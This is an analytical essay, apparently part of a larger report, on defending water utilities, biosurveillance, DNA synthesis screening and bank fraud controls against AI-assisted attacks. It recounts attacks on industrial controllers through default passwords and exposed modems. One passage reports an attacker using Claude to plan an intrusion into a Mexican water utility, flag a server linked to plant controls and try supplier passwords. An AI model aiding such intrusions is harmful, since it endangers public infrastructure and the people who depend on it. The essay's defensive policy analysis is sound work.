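In May 2017, attackers got into Equifax through an unpatched vulnerability in one of its websites and stayed for 76 days. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the device's security certificate had expired, and staff saw the suspicious activity only after they renewed the certificate at the end of July. By then the attackers had taken personal data on about 147 million people. The people in charge of the website didn't know it needed a patch, so faster patching elsewhere in the company would not have helped.

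## Industrial control systems and small utilities

Water plants and electrical substations run on *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. Equifax had a patch and failed to apply it to one website, but for these systems a patch may not exist, or installing it may mean shutting off a service people need.

Most industrial control systems are built around programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers wired to sensors and motors. In a small town's water plant, the controller reads the level in the water tower, compares it with limits an engineer has set, and starts the well pump when the level falls too low. It repeats this cycle many times a second for years. Other controllers add chlorine or run the pumps that lift sewage uphill. In a substation, similar devices measure the current on a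 power line and open a circuit breaker when, for example, a fallen tree causes a short circuit. An attacker who takes over a controller can disrupt physical equipment rather than just steal data, as they could from an office computer. For example, they can stop a pump or overflow a tank.

### Why controllers are old and hard to patch

In its guide to securing industrial control equipment, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says the equipment usually lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office computers. A utility that replaces its controllers on a 15-year cycle would replace about 3 percent of them during a six-month adaptation buffer, only slightly more than the 2 percent in the earlier illustration.

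According to American University, industrial equipment that has been in service for decades may not support modern security features, and utilities may delay updates to avoid interrupting operations. The delay is understandable because towns still need water overnight, when an office could restart its computers. David Sequino of the security company OmniTrust warns in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* that restarting a controller while it is running can immediately disrupt service.

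Engineers certify controllers that prevent explosions or dangerous build-ups of pressure as a particular combination of hardware and software, so they may have to repeat some of the tests and paperwork after a patch. Recertification matters more in a chemical plant than in a village waterworks, where the contract with the supplier is more likely to be the obstacle to patching. Small utilities usually hire an outside firm to build and program their controls. That firm may support only the versions it has tested, and it sometimes has the only copy of the program.

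Patches also can't fix a weakness in the design. Modbus, a common protocol for controllers, dates from 1979 and has no way to check who sent a command, so a controller will carry out any properly formed command that reaches it. Secure alternatives exist, but they work only if the devices at both ends support them.

Binding North American grid standards require large electricity companies to review new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A company can therefore comply and still leave a flaw unpatched for more than two months, or much longer if it has a plan. The standards mostly exclude local distribution networks, and water utilities have no equivalent rules.

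Faster patching would not help much water equipment. The security company Securin examined 236 suppliers to the water industry and found that 42 percent of the flaws in their equipment had no fix, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. The never-patched share in the patching formula, averaged over those flaws, is therefore at least 42 percent.

AI may increase that share. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that he expects "a glut of unsupported software and firmware." He argues that as AI finds more flaws, makers will run short of developer time, so they will secure their current versions and stop supporting older ones.

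### Replacing one controller

A town might have 800 water customers, one operator, and an aging controller in its treatment plant. The operator can't secure the controller alone or shut the plant down for long to do it.

1. He and a contractor list every pump, valve and sensor the controller serves, and copy its program. If they can't recover the program, the contractor has to write a new one by studying how the plant behaves.
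2. The contractor buys a newer model, converts the program to run on it, and tests it in a workshop with simulated sensor readings.
3. The operator fills the water tower and stops the plant. In Braham, Minnesota, the tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. If the imaginary town has a similar tower and keeps half the water for fighting fires, the two of them have 24 hours.
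4. They swap the controllers and check each pump, valve and alarm in turn. If the new one isn't working after about 12 hours, they put the old one back while they still have time.
5. The operator sets a new password, stores a copy of the program offline, and watches the plant closely for the next few weeks.

Grants to power utilities give a rough idea of the cost. Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, says the American Public Power Association had awarded over $14 million for 78 cybersecurity projects at 32 publicly owned utilities, or about $180,000 a project. Some of the money paid for monitoring systems, so replacing a single controller might cost much less. But if the town did have to pay $180,000, it would need $225 from each of its 800 customers, while a city with 200,000 customers would need 90 cents from each.

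The plant is shut down for less than a day. Most of the delay comes before that, while the town finds the money and a contractor and the operator fits the preparation around his other work.

### What the government knows and requires

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four fifths of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Most of the evidence about their security comes from the largest systems. In October 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scanned the 1,062 systems that serve at least 50,000 people for weaknesses visible from outside. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) lists 97 of them, serving about 26.6 million people, as having critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another 211 had less serious ones, which brings the share with vulnerabilities to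 29 percent. The scanned systems supply more than half the population but make up only about 2 percent of all systems, and none of them are small.

A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people, but not smaller ones, to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA that they have done both. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) found that 19 percent had not certified. Certification was also weak evidence of compliance. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

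The EPA had tried to go further in March 2023. States already inspect each water system's pumps, tanks and treatment, usually at least every three years. The EPA told them in a memorandum that existing rules also required them to check the cybersecurity of the controls and to make utilities correct any serious deficiency. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new rule without the public consultation required by law, and that small utilities would bear the cost. The associations also doubted that the inspectors had the expertise to check cybersecurity. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

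These were reasonable objections to the EPA's method, but nothing of similar force seems to have taken its place. In August 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still reported growing support for stricter oversight and more money. The EPA offers free security assessments and technical help, but a utility has to know about them and ask. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) also describes a pending federal rule on reporting attacks, which lawyers expected in September 2026. Reporting rules would improve the statistics but would not themselves make utilities harder to attack.

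### Aliquippa, 2023

On November 25, 2023, about six weeks after the EPA gave up, an alarm went off at the water authority of Aliquippa, a small city near Pittsburgh. Attackers had disabled a controller at a remote station that maintained water pressure for two nearby townships. The screen of the controller, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, showed an anti-Israeli message signed by a group calling itself the CyberAv3ngers. Staff switched off the automatic system and ran the station by hand, and customers kept their water.

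The attackers probably did not need an exploit, because Unitronics shipped its controllers with a default password that anyone could look up, and the one in Aliquippa was reachable from the internet. TechRadar reports that attackers used default or missing passwords to compromise at least 75 Unitronics controllers between that November and the following January. TechRadar's *US government confirms Iran is behind cyberattacks on water companies* describes a joint warning in which American and Israeli agencies blamed the CyberAv3ngers, a group they tied to the Iranian government. Unitronics later changed its software to make owners replace the default password, but this protected only those who installed the update.

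Even if the EPA's requirement had survived, an inspector would probably not have reached Aliquippa in the eight months before the attack.

### Littleton, 2023

A stealthier intrusion that year hit the electric and water departments of Littleton, Massachusetts, a small public utility that serves two towns. Chinese state hackers, whom Western governments call Volt Typhoon, got in through a firewall flaw that had been public for a year and went unnoticed for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) says the intrusion lasted from February 2023 until shortly before Thanksgiving and was part of a Chinese effort to gain access to American infrastructure in advance.

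By luck, the utility had already begun installing a Dragos monitoring system with help from the public-power grants. It sped up the installation once it learned of the break-in. Dragos's analysts found the intruders close to the operational technology, moving between computers with Windows' ordinary file-sharing and remote-control functions. The utility removed them and rearranged its network. The hackers had taken no sensitive customer data, but SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that they had stolen information about the control systems.

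MITRE credits the separation between the office network and the control network with keeping the hackers out of the controls. Dragos's case study suggests the separation was less complete, since it lists office and control traffic on the same network among the utility's earlier problems. Both accounts could be true if the utility had separated the most important equipment but not everything. The flaw was in a firewall, which is much easier to update than a controller, so prompt patching could have kept the hackers out altogether.

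### The attacks of July 2026

*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a water operator in Braham found a pump at the treatment plant had stopped working on a Monday morning in late July 2026. The plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible, according to The Hacker News (2026). ASIS International says staff disconnected the affected system, restored its program from a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. In the larger city of Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and ran all 16 sites by hand.

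More than 30 Minnesota water systems came under attack in two days. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* later put the national total for July at more than 100 exposed systems in at least 12 states.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) describes a simple attack. The attackers connected over the internet to two older models of Rockwell Automation controllers, then changed each device's network address and password so that the operators could no longer see or control it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers sat directly behind a cellular modem with no firewall.

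Accounts of the damage differ. Minnesota officials said that drinking water remained safe. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah credits manual operation and backup supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding. But the FBI had received reports of flooding and lost pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that, according to CISA, some utilities had told customers to boil their water.

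The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible. The CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks. The government had not officially accused anyone by August 12, according to WNYC's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The FBI and EPA notice doesn't mention AI, and the attackers didn't need it to log in to a controller that was open to the internet.

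### Protecting old equipment without replacing it

A defender of resilience can point out that none of these utilities had to wait 15 years for a new controller. The FBI and EPA recommend compensating controls that work with the old one:

- Put a secure gateway between the controller and the internet, so that an outsider has to get past a modern, patchable device first.
- Set a strong password, and accept connections only from known addresses.
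- Turn the controller's key switch to "run", which blocks changes to its program until someone turns it back.
- Keep a clean copy of the program, and practice running the plant by hand.

The slow turnover of industrial equipment is weaker evidence against resilience than it first appears, because utilities can often protect old equipment without replacing it. A gateway and a good password would probably have stopped both the Aliquippa attack and most of the July 2026 attacks. A gateway also protects equipment whose protocol can't check who sent a command, as long as no attacker gets behind the gateway. If one does, the operator can still switch to manual operation, which is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' sense.

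But utilities have been slow to adopt the cheap measures too. The July 2026 attackers used much the same approach as those at Aliquippa 32 months earlier. On April 7, 2026, federal agencies had also issued an advisory about Iranian-linked attacks on controllers, and they updated it on July 22 (FBI, 2026). The Minnesota attacks began four days after the update and almost 16 weeks after the first version.

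On November 17, nearly four months after the attacks, Securin found 791 controllers of one of the two Rockwell models still reachable online. Not all of them belong to water utilities, and some may be researchers' decoys. Without a matching count from July, we cannot tell how many owners had disconnected theirs.

Many owners may not know their equipment is exposed. The security company Forescout found that seven in ten exposed units were on mobile networks, TechRadar reports. Contractors often install the modems so they can fix faults remotely, and they don't always leave a record. CISA warned that routine scans may miss these modems, even at well-run utilities. Outsiders who spot an exposed device have trouble finding out who owns it. According to an earlier CISA report cited in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the agency often needed subpoenas to identify the owners of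 vulnerable infrastructure, and most of the problems it detected went unfixed for the rest of the year.

Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos agrees with CISA's advice but says in SC Media that following it takes days or weeks. A utility has to find every exposed device, rebuild remote access, change the passwords, and check the backups and each controller's program. He adds that many water utilities lack the staff to do all this at once. Smaller utilities are especially short of staff and money for defense, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026).

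Manual operation has a similar limit. Plymouth had 16 sites to run by hand. A town with one operator could run a plant and a tower that way for a day or two, but one person can't be at several pumping stations at once, and neighboring towns can't lend staff if the same attack has hit them.

The EPA's abandoned requirement might have helped here. On a three-year cycle, state inspectors would have visited nearly every community water system between March 2023 and July 2026. Some would have missed a hidden modem or accepted a vague promise to deal with it. But asking how the contractor connects to the pumps would have revealed many of the other modems, and the utilities would have had to act.

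### What still hinders attackers

Locking an operator out of a controller is much easier than using it to poison a town. An attacker who wants to overdose the chlorine has to know which controller runs the dosing pump, which number in its program sets the rate, and which alarms or mechanical limits would stop him. The next town may have a different make of controller and plant layout, so he would have to learn much of this again. Shah lists a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water among Iran's past operations, but describes the 2026 attacks as unsophisticated and opportunistic.

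Differences between small utilities' systems protect them less than they might, because many utilities hire the same contractors. The FBI and EPA noted that third parties had set up similar networks at several of the July victims, which let attackers reuse an attack that had worked on one customer against the next. That could help explain why Minnesota had 36 of the attacked systems while Michigan had nine and Georgia three, according to a CSIS count reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

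Attackers are also learning to do more than change passwords. At least one victim in July found that someone had altered the programs on its controllers. Mondaq describes related attacks in which intruders falsified what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. The information Volt Typhoon took from Littleton is the kind needed to plan a more damaging attack.

AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the stolen data. The attacker had shown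 no interest in industrial equipment, but while mapping the office network, Claude identified a server that linked the office to the plant's controls and marked it as a valuable target. It then read the supplier's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically.

None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. An ordinary defense held against an AI-assisted attack that might have succeeded against a default password. Dragos also stresses that the AI used only well-known techniques and added no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. But within hours, it gave an attacker who wasn't looking for a control system the knowledge to recognize one. This makes obscurity a weaker defense for small utilities, though an attacker would still have to learn how the plant works before doing more than switching things off.

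Serious damage has been rare so far, but defenses have had little to do with that. In November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The Center for AI Safety article attributes the general lack of infrastructure failures more to capable states' restraint than to the systems' security. Governments that fear retaliation may continue to hold back, but criminals or terrorists who gain the same abilities from an AI model have less reason to.

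## Biosurveillance and DNA synthesis screening

Two of the main defenses against biological attack, biosurveillance and synthesis screening, protect many more people than the organizations that run them. *Biosurveillance* is the continuous collection and analysis of biological samples and health data to detect outbreaks early. In *synthesis screening*, companies that make DNA to order check what was ordered and who ordered it. Screening can stop an attack before it starts, while surveillance limits the damage if one happens. Surveillance also limits the damage from natural outbreaks, which is the reason most of it exists.

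### From sample to alarm

Infected people shed many kinds of virus into the sewers, often before they feel ill. A worker at a treatment plant collects a sample, perhaps once a week, and a courier takes it to a laboratory. Technicians extract the genetic material and test it or *sequence* it (read the order of its chemical letters). Software compares the result with those from earlier weeks. If the result looks unusual, an analyst repeats the test to rule out contamination, and a health official then decides whether to warn hospitals, trace contacts or ask people to stay home.

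If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of 4 days, infections grow eightfold if a system takes 12 days from sample to alarm, and twofold if it takes 4 days. The table starts with 1,000 infections on the day of the sample and adds the time officials take to act to the delay.

| Sample to alarm | Alarm to response | Infections when the response begins |
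|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 8 days | 32,000 |
| 4 days | 8 days | 8,000 |
| 12 days | None | 8,000 |
| 4 days | None | 2,000 |

Eight days saved in the laboratory are worth exactly as much as eight days saved in the health department. A more sensitive test also saves time. If it can detect the virus at a quarter of the level, the alarm comes two doublings, or eight days, earlier. (No outbreak doubles forever, so the formula fits only the early weeks, when an alarm is most useful.)

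Two studies of measles show that sewage can contain early signs of an outbreak, but health officials can act on them only if samples are tested promptly. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reports that sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases there in August 2025. Health officials traced 225 contacts of the two patients and found five more cases. In Oregon, researchers tested preserved sewage samples after a 30-case outbreak and found measles in samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases. The health department didn't have this warning at the time, and the outbreak took 15 weeks to stop.

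### Known and unknown pathogens

Most sewage programs use tests that detect a short stretch of genetic material from one pathogen. These tests are cheap and sensitive, but somebody has to choose the pathogen in advance, and a test can fail if that stretch has changed. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* reports such a failure in Wisconsin in February 2026. Sewage testing detected one measles case before doctors reported it but missed another, caused by a variant that accounted for 5 to 10 percent of American measles cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified procedure that detects the variant better.

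If a test can miss a familiar virus because of natural variation, it cannot be relied on to detect a virus that an attacker has altered or that is new to science. *Metagenomic sequencing* does not require the laboratory to choose in advance which viruses to look for. The laboratory reads a large random selection of all the genetic fragments in the sample, and software looks for fragments that resemble known human viruses or become more common every week.

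The drawback is that most of the fragments in sewage come from bacteria, so the laboratory pays to read mostly irrelevant material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus, that analysts want to see ten such fragments before they raise an alarm, and that reading a million fragments costs $1. They would have to read a billion fragments, which would cost $1,000 a sample. With a tenth of that money, they would have to wait until the virus was ten times as common, which would take about 13 days if infections doubled every four days.

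The cost of metagenomic sequencing depends heavily on the virus. Norovirus, which infects the gut, is usually much easier to find in sewage than influenza. For respiratory viruses, it can make more sense to sequence nasal swabs, though that requires volunteers or patients. Sequencing therefore works best alongside the cheaper tests, which can cover many more places for the same money.

### Coverage and funding

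The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. Federal investment from 2021 to 2024 was more than $500 million, according to *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The system first tracked the virus that causes COVID-19 and later added influenza, mpox and others. By January 2026 it included more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people, according to The Independent. That is less than half the population. Some of the people left out live in towns that don't take part, and roughly a fifth of American households have septic tanks or similar systems, which treatment plants can't sample.

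The same article reports a Trump administration plan to cut the system's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Congress had begun to resist health cuts in general, but states were preparing for the loss because most of their programs run entirely on federal money. Colorado had funding through 2029, while some other states needed federal money to get through the next year.

The full budget for the biosurveillance system costs each American about 37 cents a year, so cutting it would save little. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues estimate that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic came only once a century, that would average $15 per person a year. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would still be well above the cost. The system would be worth much less,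 though, if officials ignored its warnings.

Other surveillance has already shrunk. FoodNet, which tracks foodborne illness in ten states, no longer requires them to report six pathogens. One of the six is listeria, which kills up to 30 percent of the people diagnosed with it. Michigan's chief medical executive, Natasha Bagdasarian, fears losing the ability to detect the next outbreak (*Public health cuts raise risk of deadlier foodborne illness outbreaks, experts say*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The federal health department denies that the cuts have hindered its response.

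The CDC also runs a program that began collecting nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at major airports in 2021 and later added wastewater from aircraft. It can detect a virus from a country that does little testing of its own. In August 2023, it found a heavily mutated new coronavirus variant in a traveler arriving from Japan.

Britain has put more emphasis on metagenomics in hospitals. A trial at St Thomas' Hospital in London sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory infections, and in December 2024 the government announced that it would extend the trial to as many as 30 sites. The European Union revised its wastewater directive in 2024 to make member states organize sewage monitoring for pathogens. The directive doesn't require metagenomic sequencing, and member states have until July 2027 to put it into national law. Many poorer cities have few sewers to sample, although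 polio programs collect samples from open drains in some of them.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A researcher who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier as a text file and receives the DNA by mail. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on checking every customer's identity. If an order contains a *sequence of concern*, one that could help someone build a dangerous agent, the supplier should also check that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. A university virologist can still order such a sequence after answering some questions.

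*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that the industry recognized the danger 20 years ago. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common protocol. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls this arrangement "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he complains that suppliers who skip the checks can win the orders that careful ones delay or refuse. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that there has been no agreed way to verify that suppliers who claim to screen do it well.

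### The American rules after May 2025

The federal government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the Biden administration required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) from April 2025, and of 50 or more from October 13, 2026.

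On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement arrived 15 months after that deadline, and the old framework's status was unclear in the meantime. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that 11 days before the October deadline, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

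The new policy came out on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, only from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
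- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy is a clear improvement on self-certification, especially since NIST will test the software and the suppliers. But it takes full effect only in October 2027, 29 months after Trump's order. That is more than three times as long as an eight-month adaptation buffer. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

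The larger weakness is that the policy applies only to people who take federal research money. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy can restrain him only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers decide to screen everyone's, and NTI notes that nothing requires them to. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that older laws bind every supplier regardless of who pays, but cover only certain regulated toxins and export-controlled sequences.

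Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports Gigi Gronvall's concern that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. It encourages makers to buy these back but doesn't require it, so the old machines may stay in use for years. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague.

Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. An open letter asked it to do so in June 2026 (GEN, 2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Bipartisan bills were before the House and Senate in November. The big DNA companies also want a law, so it is harder to blame the delay on industry resistance.

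### Suppliers outside the rules

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey that found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. The true number is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. Most of the largest suppliers, which handle much of the trade, do screen. But a supplier that says it screens may do it badly. In one test, most of the suppliers approached, including nearly all the consortium members among them, filled orders they should have questioned.

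Binding rules are rare outside the United States too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes Britain's guidance as voluntary and New Zealand's bill as stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, but adoption is not expected before 2027. China has no national screening policy, although it has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Some of the largest Chinese suppliers, such as BGI, have joined the consortium.

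Mehta and Hopkins are fairly hopeful that American rules can influence suppliers abroad. American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their argument is stronger for a law covering all American customers than for the new policy, which covers only some of them. It also doesn't apply to small suppliers that never sell to the United States.

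In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a target of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds such efforts. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers don't screen, because with 700 suppliers, 80 percent coverage would leave 140 that don't.

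Reporting dangerous orders matters as much as refusing them. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, and screening catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. A supplier picked at random then stops the order 72 percent of the time. If a refused customer can try elsewhere, his chance of success rises from 28 percent on the first attempt to 63 percent after three. If the first supplier to refuse him also reports him, and the police stop him before he tries again, it stays at 28 percent. Under the new American policy, verified screening software reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which may prove to be one of the policy's most useful provisions.

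### A fix for screening software

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested DNA synthesis screening software. The team used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the software missed some of the new versions. The work was done entirely on computers, and as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. They told the affected organizations about the gap before the public, much as security researchers do with software vulnerabilities, and screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared.

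This patching went much better than most in hospitals and utilities. Only a few organizations make screening software, and many suppliers use it, so a few updates could improve protection for people unaware of the problem. The people who had to install the fix also worked in screening, whereas a receptionist may maintain a clinic's web server.

Zakaria and colleagues report that major suppliers updated their methods, but that later tests of the updated software still found uneven performance. Suppliers that don't screen have no software to update, so they belong to the never-patched share in the patching formula, and an attacker who can choose among suppliers will look for them.

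The software will also need further updates as AI design tools improve. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write that AI agents and new laboratory techniques have already made some screening methods inadequate. They remain optimistic about better methods but admit that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and would then give it lower priority. They also can't find anyone who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

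### Whether biological defenders have more time

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight Institute reply to Thompson, treat the practical difficulty of a biological attack as a reason for confidence in resilience. An attacker may face months of failed experiments, during which a supplier, a colleague or the police may notice him. Besides screening orders, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to attempt misuse so that defenders can find the gaps.

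This is a good argument as long as laboratory work stays hard, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a 2025 trial, AI models did not help novices much in the laboratory. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. People often attribute such results to *tacit knowledge*, practical skill learned only by doing, but better models may make fewer mistakes, so part of the barrier could disappear without anyone becoming more skilled.

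Machines are also taking over some laboratory work. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in an experiment. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Making a standard protein falls far short of making a weapon, but companies that run automated laboratories will need to check their customers as DNA suppliers do. Schmitt is starting a program at Sentinel Bio to work on this.

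Screening also covers only one route, because, as Gronvall notes, there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, didn't require synthetic DNA. The FBI traced the bacteria to a US Army laboratory's stock. Sewage monitoring would not have helped either, because anthrax barely spreads from person to person. Doctors recognized the disease, and health authorities put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

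Biology gives defenders more time than software does, but mostly before an attack, when they may not know that anyone is planning one. A software maker that publishes a patch at least knows that attackers will study it, whereas a health department may get its first sign of an attack from a sewage sample. If infections are doubling every four days by then, they will more than triple during each week the department spends deciding what to do.

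## Fraud controls at banks and telephone companies

Fraud is much easier to measure than biological attack, because criminals steal from bank customers every day and the banks add up the losses. Several governments have also changed the rules on who bears those losses. This history shows how long particular defenses took to spread and what persuaded companies to install them.

### Cheaper impersonation

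Many frauds depend on pretending to be someone the victim trusts. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a caller can sound like a grandson who needs bail money. Software can also imitate a face on video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and the other participants were all fakes.

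Language models can also carry on the long written conversations that romance and investment scams require. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints from victims of internet crime, describes scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia have used trafficked workers for this job, but each worker can write to a limited number of people. If, hypothetically, a conversation costs $5 in labor and a successful one brings in $5,000, the scam breaks even when one target in 1,000 pays. If a model cuts the cost to 5 cents, the scam breaks even at one in 100,000, so scammers can profit from approaching people who are very unlikely to fall for it.

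AI helps criminals much less with collecting the money than with imitating a voice. The victim still has to send the money to an account the criminal controls, often one belonging to a *mule*, a person who receives and passes on stolen funds. A bank can stop that payment even if the voice fooled the victim.

### How much of the loss is due to AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4 percent. Investment scams made up 71 percent of the $893 million. Fake calls from relatives in distress, probably the best-known use of voice cloning, cost victims just over $5 million.

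The true share could be well above or below 4 percent. The FBI notes that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. On the other hand, the $893 million includes all losses in those cases, even if a scammer who polished his messages with a chatbot might have succeeded without it. Some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading program. The FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years, so nobody can use its data to measure how fast AI-related losses are growing.

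In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that contributed to the report, saw scam attempts rise by 62 percent at nine British institutions. If those institutions are typical, most of the extra attempts failed or brought in little money.

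### Chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to produce a new code for each payment. A criminal who records one code can't reuse it for another purchase, and extracting the key is extremely difficult.

The card networks published a common chip standard in the mid-1990s, and Britain had largely switched to chip cards by 2006. The United States kept using magnetic stripes for another decade. Banks would have had to pay for new cards and shops for new terminals, and neither would gain much until the other did the same. The bank that issued a card also usually covered the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop, so the shop had little reason to buy a terminal.

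In 2011 Visa announced that it would change this rule in October 2015, and the other large networks made similar plans. After that date, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, the shop generally bore the loss. Visa reported that the number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3 million at the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud at the shops that had upgraded fell by 76 percent.

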